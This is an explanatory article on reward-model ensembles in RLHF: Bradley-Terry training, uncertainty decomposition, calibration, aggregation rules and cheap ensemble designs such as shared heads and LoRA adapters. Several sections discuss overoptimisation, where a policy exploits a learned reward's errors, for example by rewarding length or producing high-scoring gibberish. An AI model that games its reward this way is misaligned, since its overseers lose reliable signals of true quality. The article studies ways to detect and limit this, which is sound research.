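# Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty in language-model reward models

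## What a reward model predicts and the two ways it can be uncertain

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a single number predicting how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. People can judge only a limited number of responses, so the reward model generalises from those judgements, and its scores are used in place of human opinion on the rest.

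This works to the extent that the scores are accurate. A reward model can be badly wrong on text unlike its training data, and a score of 2.3 looks the same whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Researchers have therefore tried to supplement the score with an estimate of how much the training data leaves uncertain. The most common method, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of such techniques, is an ensemble, in which several reward models score the same response and the spread of their predictions is used to estimate this uncertainty. How to interpret the spread depends on what a reward model predicts.

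### Comparisons, probabilities and the training loss

Annotators usually do not give scores. They see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, since people often find it easier to choose between options than to supply labelled examples, as Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, observe. Each record holds a prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. To get from choices to scores, most of this work relies on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

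P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all records. A record adds 0.13 to the sum if the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so confident mistakes raise the loss substantially.

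This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Such a shift also doesn't affect which response is picked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model equal to the true reward plus a constant, which gives the wrong values but ranks every response correctly. In an ensemble, however, a constant offset can look like disagreement. Two reward models may agree on every comparison while their raw scores differ by 10 points, which would produce a large standard deviation over raw scores. *RewardUQ* counters this with an extra training penalty that pulls scores towards zero. Gleave and Irving avoid the problem by measuring the spread of the predicted preference probabilities instead.

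### Optimising against the score

The policy is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the loop that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unrestrained, this can end in gibberish that scores well, a failure that Gleave and Irving recall from earlier work. The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy π₀, which is the average of log(π(y|x)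 / π₀(y|x)) over the responses of the new policy π. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where λ sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). Each response starts from its original probability and gains or loses according to its reward, and a smaller λ makes the reweighting harsher. Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, conventionally log n − (n−1)/n, or about 0.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

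An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the penalised objective can go wrong. The original policy gives two ordinary responses with probability 0.49 each and a rare one with probability 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 60 per cent acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious feature that favours the rare response. If the feature is worth 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The average acceptability is 0.74 before optimisation. At λ = 0.1 it rises to 0.82, mostly because the policy shifts from the worse ordinary response to the better one. At λ = 0.02 it falls to 0.47, because the policy now gives the rare response 86 per cent of the time. The average score still rises in both cases, from 0.45 originally to 0.53 at λ = 0.1 and 0.63 at λ = 0.02.

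### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

In real systems, the learned reward can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. Measuring it takes many human labels, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to score the result. The difference in size is deliberate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that a gold model much larger than the proxy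 imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where α measures the initial gain and β the damage that accumulates. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), so for the same α, halving β doubles the d at which further optimisation starts to lower the gold score. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

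In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

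If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy score, though more slowly in proportion to the noise's share of the variance. Such noise therefore cannot explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to out-of-distribution inputs, because optimisation moves the responses away from those that the training comparisons covered. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They did not test this interpretation in isolation. If it is right, the damage comes from inputs on which the reward model lacks data, and a good estimate of that lack could give warning. One proposed defence is to lower the reward wherever the members of an ensemble disagree.

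The 2022 experiment used GPT-3-era models, but the problem persists in newer ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, inference-time selection and direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, with diminishing returns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites theoretical work in which optimising an imperfect proxy can also produce steady improvement or immediate decline, instead of a rise followed by a fall, depending on whether the proxy's errors occur on the responses that optimisation favours.

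Collecting more comparisons is an obvious remedy, but it works slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a quarter. Their measured peaks fitted this formula closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels). Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and growth in proportion to M fitted far worse, at 0.571, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

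### Ignorance and noise

More data can remove only some of a reward model's uncertainty about a comparison. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels, such as disagreement between annotators, which collecting more labels of the same kind does not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it.

The Bradley-Terry model treats each label as a biased coin flip and the reward behind it as a fixed quantity. *RewardUQ* explains that all the aleatoric uncertainty therefore comes from the coin flip, and any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Whether the uncertainty in real preference labels separates this cleanly is contested. The aleatoric uncertainty can be large. Aouad and colleagues sampled 300,000 labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6 per cent differed from the noiseless labels even though the gold rewards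 were unchanged.

An ensemble offers a way to put numbers on the two. The entropy of a probability p, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), measures doubt about a yes-or-no outcome in bits: 1 bit at p = 0.5, falling to 0 at certainty. Let each of M members give its own probability pₘ that response A beats response B, and let p̄ be their mean. Then

total uncertainty = H(p̄)
aleatoric uncertainty = the mean of the members' entropies H(pₘ)
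epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this decomposition in 2018. The difference in the last line estimates the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains this quantity as the amount by which uncertainty about the label would shrink if one knew the right parameters.

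If five ensemble members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their entropies are 0.47, 0.88, 1, 0.88 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.74. Their mean prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and the 0.26-bit difference is the epistemic uncertainty. If all five members give 0.5, the mean prediction is the same, but the average entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

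| Members' probabilities that A beats B | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | about 0.74 | about 0.26 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

A single reward model's prediction of 0.5 does not distinguish these two cases, even though they call for different responses. If the ensemble members disagree, new comparisons should show which of them is most accurate. But if they all correctly predict an even split, annotators will remain evenly split however many are asked. Even the scattered ensemble's uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, because several of its members are individually unsure. Its epistemic uncertainty would reach the full bit only if half the members predicted 0 and half predicted 1.

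*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the entropy quantities in this decomposition can be poor estimators of what people take them to measure, but are still useful for choosing new data. Epistemic uncertainty is also not simply the part that more data reduces, because the kind of data matters. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the mutual-information term stays at one bit no matter how much data is collected from the deployment distribution, but a single observation of a different kind removes it. Similarly, in the length example, if the better answer is also the longer one in every comparison, a million more such comparisons will not separate quality from length, but a few pairs with a short good answer and a long bad one might.

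### Calibration, and why it does not vouch for disagreement

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the comparisons where it gives A a 70 per cent chance, for example, annotators choose A about 70 per cent of the time. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose there are two bins of 100 comparisons each. In the first, the average prediction is 0.8 and annotators choose the predicted response 70 times, a gap of 0.10. In the second, the average prediction is 0.6 and they choose it 62 times, a gap of 0.02. The expected calibration error is then 0.06.

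Researchers usually compute an ensemble's expected calibration error from the mean prediction alone, so it doesn't measure whether the members disagree more where the mean is wrong. Suppose the mean prediction is 0.7 on each of 200 comparisons. The true rate at which annotators choose A is 0.7 on 100 of them, 0.9 on 50, and 0.5 on the other 50. The expected number of A choices is then 140 out of 200, or 70 per cent, so the calibration looks perfect although half the predictions are off by 0.2. If the members' disagreement were informative, their predictions would vary on the 100 comparisons where the mean is wrong and agree on the rest. But as long as the means stayed at 0.7, the expected calibration error would be the same if the members did the reverse, or if they were five identical copies that never disagreed.

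Gleave and Irving's ensembles of reward models for text summaries had well-calibrated average predictions, but disagreement among the members was a poor guide to error. They tested this separately, with labels from an oracle model whose probabilities they knew exactly. The rank correlation between the members' variance and the actual error on each input was 0.36 at best, which they estimate explains about 13 per cent of the variance in error.

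## Ensembles of separately fine-tuned reward models

Gleave and Irving built their ensembles from a single pretrained language model, in three steps:

1. Copy the pretrained model's weights K times.
2. In each copy, replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs one number.
3. Fine-tune all the weights of each copy on the human comparisons, independently of the other copies.

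A common way to use such an ensemble is to score each new response with all K members, taking the mean as the reward and the spread as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If member k gives the score r_k(x, y), the mean r̄ and standard deviation u are

r̄(x, y) = (1/K) Σ r_k(x, y)

u(x, y) = √[ (1/(K−1)) Σ (r_k(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² ]

Many settings of a reward model's weights fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well. They give similar predictions on the training data but may disagree on unfamiliar responses. Each training run finds one of these settings, so training several models gives some idea of how much the choice of setting affects the predictions.

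Disagreement between models was already used as a signal in query-by-committee (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), where the next example to label is the one on which a group of models disagrees most. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used ensembles to estimate uncertainty in deep learning in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks (five by default) from different random starting weights and averaged the predicted probabilities. The loss had to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. The cross-entropy loss for reward models already meets this condition.

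Averaging the members' probabilities and averaging their rewards can give different results. If one member gives responses A and B equal rewards and another gives A a reward 6 higher than B's, their average probability that A wins is 0.75, but their average margin of 3 implies a probability of 0.95. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, so reward-model ensembles usually average the rewards.

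*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) applied ensembles to reward learning for simulated robots and Atari games. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and the team trained three reward predictors on their choices. The team put the predictors' outputs on a common scale before averaging them, and asked people to compare the pairs of clips for which predicted preferences varied most across the predictors. They called this variance a crude approximation to the uncertainty they wanted to measure.

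### Where the differences come from

If the copies started with identical final layers and saw the same data in the same order, they would end up practically identical, so the developer has to vary something. The simplest way is to change the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* varied only these two things in its five-member ensembles and kept the data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) the same. The developer can also vary the hyperparameters, but this can leave some members worse than others.

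Bootstrapping gives each member a different sample of the data. For each member, Christiano and colleagues drew as many comparisons as the dataset held, with replacement, so each trained on about 63 per cent of the distinct comparisons. Gleave and Irving instead gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal chance, separately for each member, and kept those weights throughout training, so each member trained on about half the data.

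This variety reduces accuracy because each member learns from less data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and shuffled data were enough. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* avoided bootstrapping for the same reason. In Gleave and Irving's tests, bootstrapping slightly improved the correlation between disagreement and error, but the difference was not statistically significant.

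The largest change is to pretrain each member's language model separately. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each run used a different seed, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. They could combine these into a pretrain ensemble, whose members come from different pretraining runs, or a fine-tune ensemble, whose members share one pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

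Evidence from networks whose initial weights are all random may not carry over to fine-tune ensembles. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), which studied control tasks, found that different seeds alone produced diverse reward functions. In a fine-tune ensemble, only the last layer's initial weights vary with the seed, and the members often turn out too similar.

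### What the spread estimates

The usual justification for treating the spread as uncertainty is Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the data to get a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. If the ensemble members were samples from this posterior, their spread would estimate the epistemic uncertainty under that prior. Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for large networks, and researchers disagree about whether an ensemble is an acceptable substitute.

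Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) argues that it is an approximate Bayesian method that replaces the posterior with a few equally weighted points, each at a local best fit. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) cites evidence that ensembles approximate the true posterior well in some settings.

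The main difficulty is that ordinary training doesn't determine how the members should be distributed. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, describe the posterior as the distribution over weights that minimises the average loss plus a KL divergence from the prior. A standard ensemble has no KL term. If two settings of the weights both minimise the loss, an ensemble with 90 per cent of its members at the first scores the same on the training objective as one with 10 per cent there. The actual split depends on where the members started and how they were optimised.

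*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* calculates the resulting error for a linear regression with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent changes only the part of the weights that the data determine and leaves the rest as it was randomly initialized. If the initial weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where P keeps only the directions of x that the training inputs do not cover. The Bayesian variance, with a prior of standard deviation τ, is τ²‖Px‖². If α is half of τ, the ensemble's variance is a quarter of the correct value.

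In this example the spread still ranks inputs correctly, because both formulas contain ‖Px‖², and only the size of the spread is arbitrary. The ranking can also fail if the training objective has a single best solution, because all members converge on it and the disagreement disappears, although the posterior still has some width. The paper places practical ensembles between these extremes. Members can become posterior samples if the developer draws their initial weights from the prior and anchors the training, which in practice means penalising each member for moving away from its own starting point. *RewardUQ* uses such a penalty to keep its ensemble members diverse.

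The spread also omits some of the uncertainty from having limited data. If all members train on the same comparisons, their differences show how much the result depends on the training run, but not how much it would change with another set of comparisons. In an experiment on taxi data, *Position* (2025) found that a deep ensemble's variance was below the reference variance for about 80 per cent of predictions. The gap disappeared when only variance from the training procedure was compared. Bootstrapping is an attempt to include the missing uncertainty.

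A standard deviation of 0.5 therefore does not justify a 95 per cent interval of about one point either side of the mean. The standard deviation may still help identify which scores are more doubtful, but that has to be tested.

### Combining the scores

There are four common rules for turning the members' scores into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Median:** the middle score, which a single extreme member can't move far.
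- **Minimum:** the lowest score, also called worst-case optimisation.
- **Mean minus standard deviation:** r̄ − βu, where β sets the size of the penalty. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) calls this the lower confidence bound.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses a variant of the last rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a variance penalty has to be retuned if the scale of the rewards changes.

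Suppose five members give response A scores of 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and response B scores of 5.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.6 | 2.0 | B |
| Median | 1.6 | 1.5 | A |
| Minimum | 1.2 | 1.0 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.28 | 0.30 | A |

The mean picks B because one member rates it very highly. If that member is wrong, a policy optimised against the mean can exploit its error. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward, and it has no penalty weight to tune. However, a single member that scores a good response too low can cause the minimum to reject it.

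### The free constant

These rules assume that a score of 2 means the same thing for every member. But the training loss fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so all of a member's scores for a prompt x can include a constant C(x) that differs between members and between prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the median and minimum meaningless.

In the next example, three members score responses A, B and C to the same prompt. The last two columns give the margins of A and C over B.

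| | A | B | C | A − B | C − B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Member 3 | −4 | −5 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All three members give A a 73 per cent chance of beating B, yet A's raw scores have a standard deviation of 5. The members give C chances of 50, 5 and 95 per cent of beating B, but its raw scores have a standard deviation of only 2. Both the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation would therefore choose C, even though the members disagree about it most. Once the constants (0, 5 and −5) are subtracted, both rules choose A. The mean chooses A either way, because the constants shift its score for every response by the same amount.

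Eisenstein and colleagues' remedy is to add a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each comparison. The loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would reward large sums. *RewardUQ* correctly adds it to a loss to be minimised.) For A and B, the squared sums are 1, 121 and 81. Each member can bring its penalty to zero by scoring A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, which keeps the margin of 1 and removes the false disagreement.

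The penalty has to be small because it can also compress real differences. If the data compare three responses with each other, all three pairwise sums are zero only when every response scores zero. The penalty also acts only on the training prompts, so the constants may still drift on unfamiliar ones. Measuring the spread of margins or preference probabilities avoids the problem because the constant cancels, but this gives an uncertainty for a pair of responses, not for a single response. Reward models trained on ratings of individual responses, such as toxicity labels, have no free constant.

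Members can also differ in scale. The loss constrains scale, since larger margins mean more confident predictions, but some members may still be more confident than others. If two members score A 1 point above B and a third scores B 3 points above A, B has the higher mean score even though most members score A higher. Christiano and colleagues normalised each predictor to zero mean and a constant standard deviation, which equalises the scales. With language models, normalising over the whole dataset would not remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt, and it would discard differences in confidence that might be justified.

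### The cost of K full models

Training K members takes K times the fine-tuning compute of one. The runs are independent, so a developer can do them in parallel, or one after another without raising the peak memory. A fine-tune ensemble needs only one pretrained model, which is why *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* presents it as an alternative to a larger reward model that takes relatively little compute. A pretrain ensemble also multiplies the pretraining compute by K, and Eisenstein and colleagues needed 15 pretraining runs for their three model sizes.

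Ensembles also need more memory and computation after training, because every member has to score every response. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 14 gigabytes, and five take 70. The largest best-of-n setting in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which requires 12.5 million evaluations with one reward model and 62.5 million with five.

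Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of the spread in scores. If the members' scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation estimated from five members would typically be off by about a third, compared with about 11 per cent for 42. Gleave and Irving used ensembles of up to 42 members and extrapolated that thousands might give adequate uncertainty estimates. Because thousands of full copies would be impractical, they proposed training only each member's bias terms, or training a network that generates members' weights from random noise.

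## Cheaper ensembles: adapters, shared-backbone heads, dropout and merged weights

Five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network share most of their computation. The ensembles in this section store the shared part once and give each member a small part of its own. This takes fewer resources but limits what the members can disagree about, because they all inherit the shared part's errors.

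### Several heads on one backbone

A reward model consists of a backbone, the large pretrained network that turns a prompt and response into a vector of features z, and a head, the small network that turns z into a score. The ensemble that needs the least compute has K heads trained on one backbone. With linear heads, member k's score is r_k = w_k · z, where w_k is the head's weight vector. A 7-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 features, so each extra head adds about 4,096 weights, and the backbone, which uses most of the compute, runs only once per response. Some developers instead use multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) as heads, because their hidden layer lets them respond to combinations of features.

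In the simplest version, the developer freezes the pretrained backbone and trains only the heads, so the heads cannot disagree about anything the features omit. Suppose a correct proof and a subtly wrong one have the same features z. Each head, linear or MLP, must give both proofs the same score, so every head predicts an even split between them, and adding more heads changes nothing. If the features differ slightly, as z and z′, linear head k gives a margin of w_k · (z − z′), so the heads can disagree only slightly unless their weights differ enormously. The choice of backbone therefore matters a great deal. *RewardUQ* found that model size and initialisation affected its results most, and it recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

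Linear heads on a frozen backbone are also hard to keep apart. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space and no head can get all of them right, the training loss has a single best solution, on which all the heads converge. The penalty that *RewardUQ* uses to anchor each member to its starting weights prevents this. For head k, it is

(λ/d) · ‖θ_k − θ_k,init‖²

where θ_k holds the d weights of head k and λ sets the strength of the pull. A single weight shows how this works. Near its best value θ*, the training loss is roughly (c/2)(θ − θ*)², where c measures how strongly the data determine the weight. If head k starts at a_k and the penalty is (λ/2)(θ − a_k)², the head settles at

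θ_k = (cθ* + λa_k) / (c + λ)

The spread among the heads is then λ/(c + λ) times their initial spread. With λ = 1, the heads keep 1 per cent of that spread if c is 99, half of it if c is 1, and all of it if c is 0. The heads therefore differ most where the data are least informative. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, would make them converge even there.

The alternative is to train the backbone together with the heads, so that the features adapt to the preference data. The members still share one set of features, so they all lack anything that joint training fails to encode. Averaging linear heads produces an ordinary reward model with one linear head, because the mean of w₁ · z, …, w_K · z is w̄ · z, where w̄ is the average weight vector. Any advantage over a single model must therefore come from how training shaped the backbone and w̄. Taking the minimum of the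 heads, or subtracting their spread, does produce a different kind of reward function.

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used the lowest of the reward scores from three linear heads on a shared backbone. The paper describes fine-tuning the backbone along with the heads, although one passage reads as if only the heads were trained. The reward model and policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model served as the measure of true quality. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, in a version with 25 per cent label noise. The team ran PPO for 15 epochs against a single reward model, a full ensemble of three and the three-head model, with three seeds each.

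With the single model, gold reward rose and then fell, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The three-head model reduced overoptimisation and reached gold scores similar to the full ensemble's. It also needed only one epoch of reward-model training, whereas the full ensemble prevented overoptimisation only when its members trained for three. The evidence is limited to reward curves from one small model family. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that more than three heads might add noise instead of useful diversity.

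Their calibration test provides little evidence about disagreement, because it compared the probabilities implied by the mean, the minimum and other combinations of the heads with observed preferences. The minimum was miscalibrated, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often than their probabilities implied. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that they got better results than Gleave and Irving because instruction-following is more open-ended than summarisation. They also describe Gleave and Irving's ensemble members as heads on a shared backbone, but those members were separately fine-tuned copies. Gleave and Irving therefore found a weak correlation between variance and error in members that could differ more than three linear heads can.

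### An adapter for each member

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gives each member a small change to the backbone itself. Where the pretrained network has a weight matrix W₀ of size d × d, member k uses

W_k = W₀ + B_k A_k

Training keeps W₀ frozen and changes only the member's head and the matrices A_k, of size r × d, and B_k, of size d × r, where the rank r is much smaller than d. A_k picks out r directions in the layer's input, and B_k determines how they change the layer's output. A_k starts with random values and B_k with zeros, so all members compute the same features at first and then diverge during training.

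Giving each member its own adapter allows more kinds of disagreement than training separate heads on one backbone. One adapter might produce features that let its head detect a factual error, while another adapter's features omit that information. But each adapter is a low-rank correction to the same pretrained weights W₀, so all members are likely to share gaps and biases from pretraining.

With d = 4,096 and r = 8, for example, W₀ has 16.8 million weights, and A_k and B_k together have 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. For a whole model, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that their five-member ensemble trained 1.25 per cent of the parameters of Llama 2 7B, or about 88 million weights (17.5 million per member).

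| Five members on a 7-billion-parameter backbone | Weights to store | Backbone passes per response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate full models | 35 billion | 5 |
| LoRA adapters | about 7.09 billion | 5 |
| Linear heads | about 7 billion | 1 |

The LoRA ensemble takes about 14.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 70, but it saves far less computation when scoring. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so each member needs its own pass through the network.

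*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* compared three-member ensembles of adapters, linear heads and separate models, all built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters alone performed poorly because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. The researchers therefore first trained the backbone jointly with several linear heads on AlpacaFarm's noisy preference data, then froze it and trained the adapters and heads on human preferences.

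In best-of-n sampling with n of 50, 100 and 200, GPT-4 compared the chosen responses with those of a GPT-3 baseline. Over ten seeds, the LoRA ensemble and the ensemble of separate models had the highest win rates, but all the methods scored between roughly 42 and 48 per cent. Under PPO, with five seeds, the LoRA ensemble did better than the linear heads and the single model. The team could not run the ensemble of separate models under PPO because all the models would have had to be loaded at once.

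On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn questions, the PPO policy trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the one trained with the linear-head ensemble scored 4.20 ± 0.10. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty. The order of the training data may also explain part of LoRA's advantage, since its members trained only on human comparisons in the final stage of training. The results also list 4.16 ± 0.14 for an "ensemble of single" models, which conflicts with the statement that this ensemble could not run under PPO. That row may refer to a single reward model.

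All the main results used the mean reward. Subtracting 0.1 or 0.5 standard deviations from it made no significant difference, so the study is evidence that ensembles can improve the average score, but it provides little evidence about the value of their disagreement. *RewardUQ* later made a similar criticism, noting that the comparison covered only downstream performance.

Zhai and colleagues looked at disagreement more directly. They found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and blamed a lack of diversity. Their remedy was to stack the members' A_k matrices into one matrix A and reward it for containing many independent directions. For each comparison, training maximises

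log σ(r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻)) + λ · ‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F

with the second term averaged over the adapted layers. Here r̄ is the members' mean reward. The nuclear norm ‖A‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares, and dividing by it stops the term from growing just because the weights do.

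For example, two rank-1 adapters might each have an A matrix that is a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the stacked matrix has singular values of √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If they are perpendicular, both singular values are 1, and the ratio is √2, or about 1.41.

Different A matrices do not guarantee different predictions, because the B matrices and later layers can cancel the difference. Random rows with thousands of entries are also nearly perpendicular from the start, so the term can do little more than keep them that way. The first part of the objective applies only to the mean reward. In an ensemble of two, one member can score the rejected response 1 point higher if the other scores the chosen response 3 points higher, because the mean margin is still 1. Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, these members are then not plausible reward models individually,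 so their spread is harder to interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

The experiments used five-member ensembles. For summarisation, the reward model was OPT-350M, the policy was OPT-1.3B, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the comparisons. For question answering, both the reward model and the policy were Llama 2 7B, trained on Anthropic's human preferences for helpful answers.

| Reward model | Training | Accuracy | Reported calibration error |
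| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-350M | One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT-350M | LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT-350M | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B | One fully fine-tuned model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 7B | LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 7B | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term did not change accuracy on the smaller model and raised it by one percentage point on the larger. The calibration errors are implausibly large. A model that is right 69 per cent of the time would usually have an error of about 0.31 even if it assigned a probability of 1 to its preferred response in every comparison. The paper's formulas may explain this. They group comparisons by the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards, and count a prediction as correct if that difference is positive.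 If the difference keeps its sign, almost every bin contains only correct or only incorrect predictions. Small differences, with probabilities near 0.5, then produce errors near 0.5 however well calibrated the model is.

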